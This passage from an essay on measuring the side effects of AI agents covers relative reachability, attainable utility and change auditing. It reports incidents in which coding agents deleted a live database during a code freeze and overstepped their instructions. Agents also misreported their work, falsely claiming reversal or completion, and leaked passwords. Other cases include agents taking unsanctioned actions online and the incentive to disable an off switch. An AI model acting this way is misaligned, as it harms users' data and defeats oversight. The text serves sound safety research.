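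- For the American water attacks, CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese trade article of 17 August, says there was no evidence that the attackers used AI. Two days later, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against another make of industrial controller. WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) summarises this activity as reconnaissance and preparation.
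- In Britain, a power plant reportedly shut down for four days after a break-in, without affecting the wider supply. Sabin notes that key details remain unknown, including the type of plant.

AI agents did more of the work in a set of break-ins in July 2026. CBINEWS, citing foreign media, describes an attack system that used up to eight AI sub-agents to break into at least seven energy companies and steal data and passwords. Nothing physical moved, so the displacement score is again close to zero.

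None of these accounts shows an AI agent stopping or moving equipment at a working site, but AI agents have done so in a laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests by the consultancy Booz Allen on an isolated set of industrial systems. The AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes. Starting from a foothold at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Designers can no longer assume that an agent with only computer access is unable to affect physical equipment.

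### How far ahead the measure looks

An agent that is choosing an action needs a forecast of its impact up to some time horizon. For the cold store, the choice of horizon changes the displacement score by a factor of 400 trillion:

| Horizon | What has happened by then | Mass × distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10:01 p.m. | The relay has opened | 10⁻⁶ kg·m |
| 6 a.m. | The food has spoiled where it stood | 10⁻⁶ kg·m |
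| Noon | Lorries have taken the food to a tip, 10 km from the shops it was meant for | 4 × 10⁸ kg·m |

The score rises only later in the morning, after the food has spoiled. It would rise even if the company left the food in the store, because the shops would otherwise have received it by noon. If the shops are 5 km away, the score would be 2 × 10⁸ kg·m. A measure that also tracked temperature would register the failure soon after the compressor stopped.

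Many training methods discount later consequences, which shortens the horizon even if the designer sets no limit. If each minute reduces the weight by 1%, a loss eight hours away counts for about 0.8% (0.99⁴⁸⁰) of what it would count for now. That may be reasonable for a robot clearing a table, but a controller's actions can take all night to cause damage.

Some delays are much longer. At the larger Polish heat plant, an intruder copied the database of user accounts in July 2025, and the attempt to destroy data came in December. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people did both. If they did, a forecast made in July that looked one month ahead would have missed the attack. The FBI and EPA also mention an organisation that found altered control programs at several of its sites. An altered program may do nothing until a tank fills or a pump restarts, and the designer cannot know how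 long that will be.

Extending the horizon has a drawback, because chaotic differences unrelated to harm also build up over time, in traffic as well as in the air.

### What the model of the world has to contain

A longer horizon helps only if the agent's model includes the controller. Suppose a household robot trains in a simulator that records the position of every object but leaves out the wiring. The robot knocks a wall switch that controls a freezer. In the simulator, the switch moves 5 mm and the freezer stays where it is. The robot could look a year ahead and still predict no further effect, because nothing in the model connects the switch to the freezer.

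The model also has to cover the kind of harm that results. If a machine breaks apart, tracking positions may be enough. If a service stops, as in Lviv, the model needs to include what the service provides, such as the temperature of the flats. In the CrowdStrike case, it would need to include whether hospitals could see their patients.

False readings are harder to score because the harm comes from what people fail to do. Suppose the agent leaves the cold store's compressor alone but makes the thermometer display −18 °C permanently. The food is fine while the compressor works, but if the compressor fails a week later, nobody notices and the food spoils. To assign any impact to the false reading in advance, the agent's model has to include the technician who looks at the display and the chance that the compressor will fail. It must also track the store's true temperature separately from the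 displayed one, or it will predict that the food stays frozen.

### "It becomes physical in the end"

Someone who prefers physical measures could reply that all this harm eventually becomes physical. Food rots, flats get cold and patients miss treatment. On this view, a designer who measures the physical world well enough doesn't also need to count messages or data.

Much of the reply is right. The harm in most of these incidents did reach people through something physical, and displacement is just the crudest measure of physical change. A measure that tracked temperatures, water quality and whether machines still worked would have registered the harm in Lviv, at the cold store and to the centrifuges. Physical results also help separate dangerous commands from harmless ones, which counting bits cannot do when both are one bit long, and an auditor may be able to check those results independently,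 as outsiders did at Natanz when the plant's own screens showed nothing wrong.

But the agent needs the score before it acts. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, by which time millions of computers had crashed. If an agent had released that file and waited for physical damage to lower its reward, it would have learned of its mistake too late to prevent the crashes.

A late score can still be used to train the agent for next time, but it is a poor training signal for two reasons. First, the agent takes many other actions before the score arrives. An agent that takes one action per second takes 28,800 actions in the eight hours before the food spoils, and the spoilage alone does not show which of them caused it. Second, the outcome depends partly on luck. Suppose that operators as quick as those at the smaller Polish heat plant would save the heating nine times out of ten. Shutting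 down the turbine would then leave an average of 5,000 of the 50,000 residents without heat. But nine times out of ten, nobody would lose their heating, and an agent that learned only from the final result would treat the shutdown as harmless.

A forecast avoids both problems because the agent can estimate the 5,000 before sending the command. To do that, it has to predict how the controller will respond to the message, what the turbine will do, and whether the operators will notice in time. So even a designer who wants to score only physical results has to model the information flows that lead to them.

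## Recording changes to files, databases and accounts

Harm that stays inside a computer is often easier to observe than harm that reaches a cold store. A computer can copy its files before an agent starts work and compare the copies with the files afterwards, so nobody has to forecast what a controller will do. An impact measure based on such comparisons would register the overwriting of 10,000 customer records in test action (b), which hardly counts as movement.

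### Comparing before and after

Suppose a company asks an agent to correct the addresses of 40 customers who have moved. An auditor first takes a snapshot, a copy of every file, database record and setting that the agent could change. When the agent has finished, the auditor takes a second snapshot and lists the differences. The list contains 52 changed records. The task called for 40 of those changes and, according to the database's log, sales staff made another nine, so the remaining three are side effects.

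In symbols, the auditor counts the items in

C − T − O

where C is the set of all changes, T is the changes the task required, and O is the changes other people and programs made. Removing O turns a comparison with the starting state into an approximate comparison with inaction. It is only approximate because colleagues react to what the agent writes. If the agent wrongly marks a customer's account as closed and a colleague then deletes the customer's orders, the log attributes the deletion to the colleague. An auditor can also run two copies of the system, one with the agent and one without, which is rarely possible with a kitchen. But nobody from sales works in the copies, so their reactions drop out of the comparison altogether.

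In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a filesystem that lists what each command changed and holds the changes back until the user accepts them. They tried it on 11 small programming tasks in which a routine command also did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without the filesystem, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the tasks. With it, Claude Code saw the list of changes and undid the damage in eight.

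In the other three, Claude Code mistook the damage for part of the job. One script copied a project's source code to another folder and then deleted the original. Claude Code noted the deletion but treated it as normal for that kind of script. Its list of changes was accurate, but it wrongly put a harmful change in T.

A list of changes for each command also shows which command caused each change. A single comparison at the end shows only the net result, so if the agent deletes a file and later restores it, the comparison shows no change.

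### What a comparison of files misses

Reading a file does not alter its contents, so a comparison cannot show that an agent has read a password. It also misses what happens on other people's computers, including messages received, orders placed and accounts charged.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a 35-megabyte dataset. The agent chose a database meant for large companies, at $375 a month, and duplicated other services. The developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400, when the work should have cost roughly $30. Comparing the files on the developer's computer would not have revealed this. A snapshot of the cloud account taken as soon as the agent finished would have shown a few new services but no large bill yet.

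The auditor therefore also needs a log of every outgoing call, with its time, destination, contents and reply. In another case that Al Hasan and Biswas describe, an agent trying to fix a web service that kept refusing access searched the developer's computer for passwords. It found some in a settings file and put them in a web request, which left them in an outside service's logs. This could happen without changing any file on the computer. The log would contain the request, but someone would still have to recognise the passwords in it. Working out how many bits of a secret have escaped needs a different kind of measure.

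A useful log has to record which files the agent's commands opened and changed, because a command's name may reveal little about its effects. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an agent uses an ordinary build command to build a program containing a malicious component, which reads the user's login key and alters the computer's settings.

Many programmers already use Git, a program that keeps a history of a project, to compare files. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git misses files outside the project and any that the user has set it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, so an agent that can delete files can delete the history.

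An agent's account of what it changed can be false, so recording the changes requires inspecting the system itself. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent erased a file and then immediately said that no problems had occurred. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who had told Claude to add new code without touching the existing code. Claude changed a settings file anyway, then said that it had reversed the change and that a comparison showed no differences, but the change was still there.

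### What agents have damaged

Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. They set aside 83 reports that described a weakness without showing harm. The other 207 were 158 incidents and 49 demonstrated attacks. Writes, such as replacing a file's contents with placeholder text, made up 44% of the 207, deletions 39% and leaked secrets 17%.

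A comparison that covered every file could therefore detect about five in six of these cases, but would miss the leaks. It would have to extend well beyond the folder the agent was working in, because in 42% of the reports the harm reached outside the project, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%).

These shares cover only incidents that someone noticed and reported. Among the reports that indicate when the user found out, 83% of users noticed at once and 10% noticed later. In the remaining 8%, the user never knew, and security researchers reported the incident, typically a silent leak of passwords. Because users can miss such leaks, the true share of leaks may well be higher than 17%.

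Al Hasan and Biswas started from 16,586 GitHub reports about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary work. Of these, 411 degraded a system, 170 lost data, 101 breached security and 48 cost money, and many did more than one of these. They graded each failure from 1 to 5 for damage and repair effort, and put 326 (60%) in the top two grades.

Al Hasan and Biswas's grades differ greatly from a count of changes. They gave the highest grade both to an agent that deleted 3,421 lines of working code and to one that ran up a $2,400 cloud bill by creating a few services. A count of changes would score the deletion hundreds of times higher.

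Neither study can show how often agents do damage, because neither includes runs where nothing went wrong. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, looked for harm in a laboratory instead. They took 66 harmless tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer and had AI models write 361 slightly altered versions that still read like innocent requests. If the agent did no harm, a model reworded the request and tried again, up to ten times.

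The researchers kept only tasks that had caused no harm in repeated runs with the original wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 eventually did something harmful in 72.5% of the cases involving the operating system and 60.8% of those involving several applications. The harm was high or critical in about one case in ten. An AI evaluator made these judgements. Three researchers checked a sample of the harms it had flagged and confirmed 79.5%.

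These percentages are much higher than an ordinary user should expect, because the search was designed to find problems. Still, a harmless request can lead to a dangerous change, even a tiny one. In one example, the user wanted to create an account with limited access, and the agent switched on password login for the whole computer, which made every account on it easier to break into. Such a change may be a single word in a settings file, so a count of changed records would score it as 1.

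### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. The project was under a "code freeze", meaning nobody was to change the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent ran commands without permission during the freeze and deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

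When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had destroyed months of work in seconds. It also wrongly said that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. Fortune describes the recovery as manual and adds that the agent may have made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options.

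Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything.

During a freeze, T is empty, so any change the agent makes is a side effect. If each executive and each company counts as one record, the score was about 2,400 after the deletion and zero once Lemkin had the data back. Neither number is satisfactory, because the first would be the same if the loss were permanent and the second leaves out the time the database was missing and the work of recovering it.

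An auditor who believed the agent would have reported the first number as a permanent loss. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim from an agent, and an auditor can test it by trying to restore the backup.

Restoring a saved state can have side effects. According to a description quoted by The Stack, Replit's rollback covers edits by both the user and the AI, database changes, and the conversation with the AI. If a user has done two hours of good work since the last saved state, a rollback removes that work along with the damage.

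### What can be undone

A measure can account for recovery by weighting each change by how hard it is to undo, whereas displacement and heat are the same whether or not a backup exists. If an easily reversed change counts as 0.01 and a permanent one as 1, the Replit deletion scores 24 and the customer table, which has no backup, scores 10,000.

Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, the damage was easy to repair in 31% and took substantial effort to repair in 29%. The other 40% involved permanent loss, which was total in 23% of these reports and partial in 17%.

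Software can make some otherwise permanent changes repairable. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes snapshots of an agent's local files and running programs, and can reverse changes to a remote database. Most remote services do not let an outsider take a snapshot, so Planarian prepares to undo each change separately. When the agent sends a command that alters or deletes rows, Planarian saves the old values, runs the command, and notes which rows it affected. To roll back, it works backwards through the agent's commands, restoring the old values and deleting the rows that the agent added. Across 50 database tasks, Planarian added 3% to the completion time.

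The guarantee holds only if nobody else is working on the same data. If a colleague has edited a row since the agent did, restoring the old value could erase the colleague's edit. Planarian also blocks any call that would change a remote service if it cannot undo the call. That rule is sensible for a database, but it would prevent an agent from sending an email.

No rollback can undo a disclosure. Zhong and colleagues observe that a leaked credential, such as a password or key, cannot be "unread". A password the agent has read may also remain in the agent's record of the conversation, which Planarian deliberately leaves in place after a rollback so that the agent can learn from failed attempts.

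The owner of a leaked key can replace it, making the outsider's copy useless. But the outsider keeps any data already obtained with the key, and a patient cannot make leaked medical records useless by replacing them. Likewise, deleting an email from the sender's folder does not repair the damage it has done to someone's reputation.

Nobody can reverse a disclosure, so any intervention should come before the agent reads the secret. When an agent tries to open a file outside the project for the first time, the filesystem built by Zhong and colleagues pauses and asks the user. On 112 routine tasks, it interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code on its own. The success rates were almost the same, at 99% and 98%.

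### Doing the right thing twice

Repeating an action that the task required can be a side effect. Suppose an agent tries to charge a customer's card and the connection fails before a reply arrives. The agent cannot tell whether the charge went through. If it gives up, the company may not get its money, but if it tries again, the customer may pay twice.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 runs of office tasks with six simulated services, including billing and email. The simulator kept a ledger of everything the services did. For each effect the task required, Li counted how many times it happened during the run (x) and how many instances remained at the end (ℓ).

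If an agent charges a customer twice and then refunds one charge, x is 2 and ℓ is 1. The customer has paid the right amount, so the final balance doesn't show the duplicate charge. Li still counts a duplicate because x exceeds the one charge the task required. This seems right, since the extra charge may have overdrawn the customer's account before the refund arrived.

When a reply was lost, the best models checked whether the action had gone through before trying again, and repeated it in only 0.5% of runs. But in 56% of runs where the first request was merely slow, the agent checked, found nothing and tried again, and then both requests went through. Waiting longer before checking helped only partly. When requests could take anything from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited an hour still caused duplicates in 16% of runs.

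In other runs, the network delivered a single request twice, which produced a duplicate 74% of the time. The agent's log of outgoing calls would show one charge while the customer's statement showed two, so an auditor also needs the service's own records. The auditor could not rely on the agent's report, because agents described the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had caused a duplicate.

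Slow requests also affect when the auditor should take the second snapshot. An auditor who takes it as soon as the agent stops could miss a charge that goes through an hour later. Li let all pending requests finish before grading a run.

To prevent duplicates, the agent can attach a unique label, called an idempotency key, to each request, so that the service ignores a second request with the same label. When Li made all the simulated services accept these labels, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. A designer could therefore penalize an agent less for labelled requests, which are safer to repeat.

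### Attempts that fail

A log of outgoing calls also includes actions that failed. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in a cybersecurity test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. In its technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), the institute said that the attempts were unsuccessful and that it knew of no real-world harm.

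The realised impact of such an attempt is close to zero, but the attempted impact may be large. If a system's defences stop 49 out of 50 attempts to delete 10,000 records, each attempt destroys 200 records on average, although comparing the database before and after an attempt would nearly always show no change. A penalty meant to influence the agent's choices should use the average, as with the turbine shutdown that quick operators usually compensate for. Someone who has to report the damage to customers needs the realised impact. An auditor should record both, because the next system the agent tries may have weaker defences.

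### Scoring the four test actions

The table scores each test action by what a comparison would find. As before, a customer record is 1,000 bytes long.

| Test action | Records changed | Data changed | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Broken vase | 0 | None | No |
| (b) Overwritten customer table | 10,000 | 10 million bytes | No, because there is no backup |
| (c) Leaked key | 0, or 1 counting the sent email | None, or a few thousand bytes | No, though the owner can replace the key |
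| (d) Cold store | 1 setting | 1 bit | The setting can, but spoiled food cannot |

The customer table now scores highest by a wide margin, which is an improvement on measuring displacement. The vase scores zero unless someone keeps an inventory that includes it. The key and the cold store score close to zero.

Counting bytes produces the worst rankings. If the agent's work adds 50 million bytes to a log file that nobody will open, the log scores five times as much as the lost customer table, and 400 million times as much as the command that ruins 40 tonnes of food. Compressing a folder would also score highly because it replaces nearly every byte, even though it loses no information.

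Counting records is better, but the result depends on what the auditor treats as one record. The customer table can count as one database file or 10,000 rows, and the log as one file or perhaps 500,000 lines. Overwriting the table and writing the log get the same score if the auditor counts files, but writing the log scores 50 times worse if the auditor counts rows and lines.

Weighting by reversibility reduces the log's score, because anyone can delete a log. With a weight of 0.01, its 500,000 lines count as 5,000, which is still half as much as the customer table. The designer would have to give logs a lower weight than customer records, which is a judgement about what matters to the company.

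If no records changed, the same weighting still scores the leaked key as zero, because the weight is multiplied by the number of changed records. A disclosure therefore needs a separate entry, which can come from the log of outgoing calls.

For the cold store, the weighting makes the score a worse measure of impact. The agent changed one setting, which an operator can change back in a second, so the score falls from 1 to 0.01. The auditor has to ask whether someone can undo the consequences of the change, and by when. Until some point in the night, switching the cooling back on saves the food. At 6 a.m. an operator can still switch it on, and a comparison of settings would then find no change, but the food has already spoiled.

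## Measuring lost and gained options

A designer can measure a loss such as the spoiled food by scoring each action on how much it reduces what the agent can do afterwards. An action that removes many options then scores high, even if it changed only one setting.

### Relative reachability

A simple measure of this kind is how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call this "unreachability" and found it too crude. One irreversible action raises the score to its maximum, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

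One test uses a small grid where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the side, where it can still be moved. The agent cannot exactly undo either push, because it ends up on the far side of the box. Both pushes therefore get the maximum impact score, so the agent takes the shorter route and pushes the box into the corner.

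Their alternative, relative reachability, covers every state of the world that has become harder to reach:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Here sₜ is the current state, s′ₜ is the baseline state, and S is the set of all possible states, of which there are |S|. R(x; y) is the reachability of state y from state x, meaning how easily the agent can get from x to y. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. With a discount of 1% per step, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. The formula averages the losses in reachability over all states s, and the "max" makes it ignore gains.

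Suppose the world consists of two facts, whether the vase is whole and whether the customer table is intact. At the start the agent can reach all four possible states, since it could break the vase, overwrite the table, do both or do neither. Breaking the vase puts two of them out of reach, which scores 0.5 if there is no discount. Overwriting the table as well leaves only one state and raises the score to 0.75.

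So the measure reflects how many losses there are, but not how important each one is. Overwriting the table alone would also score 0.5, as would permanently losing any other yes-or-no fact. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, and learning the weights from human feedback.

The exact calculation also quickly becomes impossible, because it covers every pair of states. Twenty yes-or-no facts make about a million states and a trillion pairs, and the customer table alone holds 80 million bits.

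### Turner's case against measuring the world's state

Alex Turner argues that an event feels like a big deal when it changes how well people can get what they want, and that impact is not mainly about the state of the world. Jumbling up stars that nobody could ever reach would change the state of the world enormously but matter to no one. Losing your keys, failing a crucial exam or losing a large part of your memory can be a disaster, even though it changes very little physically.

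He also points out that a $20,000 bonus would feel just as big if you forgot what everything is made of. If people judged impact by comparing detailed descriptions of the world, changing those descriptions should change how big the bonus feels.

Some events matter only to those with particular goals. Turner imagines robots that value collections of pebbles, and one day all their pebbles turn into worthless obsidian. The robots have lost everything they value, but a human would hardly care. An asteroid hitting the Earth, however, is bad for everyone living there, including the robots, because they can't collect pebbles if they are destroyed. This gives designers some hope of measuring impact without knowing exactly what people value, since an action that interferes with a wide range of goals probably interferes with theirs too.

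Turner concedes that an event can have an impact only if something is physically different, but he denies that every physical difference is an impact. What an agent can achieve depends on the state it is in, so a measure of what it can achieve still needs a description of that state. Turner accepts any description that can represent what people care about, which is a demanding condition. When a software agent leaks a key by email, for example, the difference that matters is the email in a stranger's mailbox, and a description that covers only the company's own network omits it.

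The example of the stars is therefore a good reason not to measure impact by adding up changes, which is how displacement measures and counts of changed records work. But a designer who accepts Turner's argument still has to decide what the state includes.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, turned the idea into a penalty called attainable utility preservation, or AUP:

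PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

Here s is the current state, a is the action being considered, and "no-op" means doing nothing for one step. The designer supplies auxiliary goals, numbered i, that are separate from the agent's task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total score the agent could expect on goal i, with later points discounted, if it took action a now and then did its best at goal i. The vertical bars take the absolute value of each difference, so gains in ability count as well as losses.

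The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is the task reward and λ is the weight of the penalty, like μ in the general form. SCALE(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, no-op), or everything the agent could achieve on the auxiliary goals after doing nothing. Dividing by it means that the result does not depend on whether the designer marks goals out of 10 or out of 1,000.

Turner and colleagues penalised an agent for becoming more capable because it might otherwise resist shutdown. An agent that people are about to switch off will soon be unable to achieve anything. If it disables the switch, it becomes better able to achieve almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalise it for doing so.

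Counting gains also counts some of the information that flows to an agent. Suppose an administrator's password appears on a shared screen for a minute and the agent copies it. No existing record changes, but the agent gets a penalty because it can now do things it could not have done if it had waited. If the same password is in a file that the agent can open at any time, reading it adds almost no penalty, because Qᵢ(s, no-op) already includes the option of opening the file later if goal i requires it.

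### Scoring the four test actions

Suppose one agent can operate the robot arm, the customer database and the cold store. The designer chooses three auxiliary goals, each worth up to 10 points: putting flowers in the vase, emailing an invoice to every customer, and getting the food to the shops by noon. After doing nothing, the agent could still score 10 on each, so SCALE is 30. The table shows what it could score after each test action.

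| Test action | Flowers | Invoices | Food | Penalty | Penalty / SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Broken vase | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.33 |
| (b) Overwritten customer table | 10 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 0.40 |
| (c) Leaked key | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| (d) Cold store, looking ahead to 6 a.m. | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.33 |

Overwriting the table also costs 2 points on the food goal, on the assumption that some of the shops' addresses were in it.

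The cold store gets its score only because the agent looks ahead. The basic formula gives the command almost no penalty, because it assumes that the agent would start on the food goal at the next step and switch the cooling back on. Turner and colleagues found this problem with an off switch that took effect after a delay. Their solution is to simulate the futures with and without the action, as with the vase on the moving belt, and compare the agent's prospects at the end. The agent does nothing more during the simulation, so by 6 a.m. the food has spoiled only in the future with the command.

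A one-bit command can now score as high as a broken vase, which was not possible when measuring displacement or counting changed data. But breaking the vase also scores as high as losing 40 tonnes of food, because the designer made each goal worth 10 points. Turner and colleagues argue that damage to something useful interferes with many goals. A longer list would probably contain more goals that need the food than the vase, so losing the food would score higher. With only three goals, the designer has to weight them by hand.

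The leak of the key gets a penalty of zero because the agent can still do everything it could do before. Suppose the designer adds a fourth goal, also worth 10 points, of keeping outsiders away from customers' files. If the state description leaves out what outsiders know, the agent still expects 10 points after the leak. If the description includes what they know, the agent might expect only 6, since it could replace the key but perhaps not before the outsider had copied some files. The penalty would then be 4. AUP penalizes the disclosure only if the description includes what outsiders know and at least one goal depends on secrecy.

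Relative reachability needs only the fuller description to count the leak as a lost option. Once the outsider has read the key, the agent can never again reach a state in which the outsider has not seen it. The same is true of a customer who has read a thank-you note, so without weights the measure would treat the note and the leak as equally irreversible.

### Results in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. In each, the agent had at most 20 moves to complete a simple task while avoiding a particular side effect: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet that was on its way to someone. In these tests, standard AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that step (the stepwise baseline), counts gains as well as losses, and looks several steps ahead.

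| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Standard AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, counting losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

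The last three rows each differ from standard AUP in one design choice, and each choice causes at least one failure. Relative reachability failed twice because this version counted only losses and compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with AUP's settings. Krakovna and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own grids, where both relative reachability and attainable utility failed the sushi test when the baseline was the starting state.

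Turner's tests used random auxiliary goals. The researchers expected that if these goals were unrelated to one another, it would take a huge number before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". In the crate world, about five were enough. This supports the idea that losing the ability to do one thing usually means losing the ability to do others.

Random goals may work less well in a more detailed world. If the state included the position of every air molecule, most random goals would be about air the agent cannot control, so overwriting the customer table would hardly change how well the agent could achieve them.

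These grids had only dozens of states, while the game *SafeLife* has billions. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced the game as a test for side effects, and concluded that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP there six months later with a single auxiliary goal. They let an agent move at random and trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number high, a goal with no obvious meaning to a person. The agent's real task was to build patterns of grey cells or remove red ones, and the side effect was damage to green cells.

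One experiment compared AUP with an agent that had no penalty and with one penalized for each cell that differed from its starting state. This penalty resembles a count of changed records.

| Task | Side effects with AUP, relative to no penalty | Reward with AUP, relative to no penalty | Penalty on changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
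| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Build, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Build, while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher | Usually no reward at all |

In two of the three worlds where little happened without the agent, penalizing changed cells prevented more damage than AUP. In the world that kept changing by itself, the agent with the changed-cell penalty wandered about and achieved nothing, probably because it was penalized for changes it had not caused. A shared database is more like this last world because other people change it too, although an auditor with good logs can remove their changes from the count.

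The experiment favoured the simpler penalty in one respect. The researchers scored damage by how far the green cells were from where they would have been without the agent. In a static world, a count of changed cells measures nearly the same thing.

AUP was also sensitive to its settings. With four or eight auxiliary goals it did worse than with one, and with a large enough λ the agent stopped moving. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent may have distant effects that do not show up in its auxiliary values, and most of an email's effects are distant in this sense.

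### Interfering and offsetting

Two mistakes come from the choice of baseline. An agent may interfere with what others are doing, for example by taking sushi off a conveyor belt. It may also undo its own good work, which researchers call offsetting, for example by putting a rescued vase back on the belt.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) formally defines interference. In the paper, side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later. An agent that breaks a vase cannot put flowers in it tomorrow. The agent therefore earns a bonus for being able to complete possible future tasks. It has an incentive to interfere if, with the reward for the current task removed, it can earn a bigger bonus by departing from its default behaviour. For example, an office agent with such a bonus might lock old files that a colleague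 was about to delete, because some future task might need them.

The remedy is to give credit only for future tasks that would also have been possible by default. If a task would take n steps from the agent's present state and n′ steps from the default state, the agent's credit is γ raised to the larger of n and n′, where γ is the discount per step. In the default world the customer has eaten the sushi, so n′ is infinite and the agent gains nothing by saving the dish. The paper proves that this removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without randomness. In the sushi test, the agent interfered once per run without the remedy and never with it. When a neural network estimated the bonus instead, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per run without the remedy and 0.05 times with it.

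Offsetting is harder to deal with because it is sometimes desirable. In an example from the same paper, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase breaks by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Similarly, an agent that makes a folder public to transfer a large file would have no reason to make it private again.

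The 2020 paper therefore recommends comparing the world with one in which the agent did nothing from the start. The agent then has a reason to close the door, but also to put the rescued vase back on the belt. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) treats this as a trade-off between desirable properties of a baseline.

One way to prevent bad offsetting is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* gives three objections to this:

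- A reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also outweigh the harm the work does.
- Many tasks have no clear finished state to reward.
- An agent that goes on earning after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off.

The paper suggests letting the agent undo the means it used, such as opening the door, but not the results of its task, such as the vase being safe. This requires a causal model that separates means from results. The paper describes offsetting as unsolved, and no test in these grids shows otherwise.

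The simulation used to look ahead assumes that the agent does nothing after its action, so an agent that jumps cannot plan its landing. An agent that turns off a cold store for a ten-minute defrost is penalized for spoiling all the food, even if it intends to turn the cooling back on. *Challenges* proposes simulating what the agent plans to do instead. That would remove the penalty for the defrost, provided the plan is reliable. If the agent crashes after nine minutes, the food still spoils, so assuming inaction has some merit for commands that are dangerous to leave half done.

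### Whose options count

Turner's argument is about what matters to people, whereas the Q values in AUP measure what the agent can achieve. Damage often affects both, since a broken machine is useless to both the robot and the workers. An information leak, however, harms someone else without reducing what the agent can achieve, because the agent keeps its copy. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) draws the same distinction, noting that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options.

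Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed including other people's prospects directly. When the agent finishes, it receives

α₁ × (its own reward) + α₂ × Σ P(V) V(s′)

leaving out a discount. Each V is a guess at how well someone could do from the final state s′, and P(V) is the probability the agent gives to that guess. The numbers α₁ and α₂, which the paper calls "caring coefficients", set how much the agent's own reward and other people's prospects count.

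For the leaked key, suppose the agent gives equal weight to the company, whose prospects fall from 10 to 4, and to the outsider, whose prospects rise from 0 to 6. The average is 5 both before and after the leak, so the leak carries no penalty. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also offer a version that replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so that one party's gain can't offset another's loss. In this version, the company's loss of 6 lowers the average by 3, and the agent is penalized for the leak.

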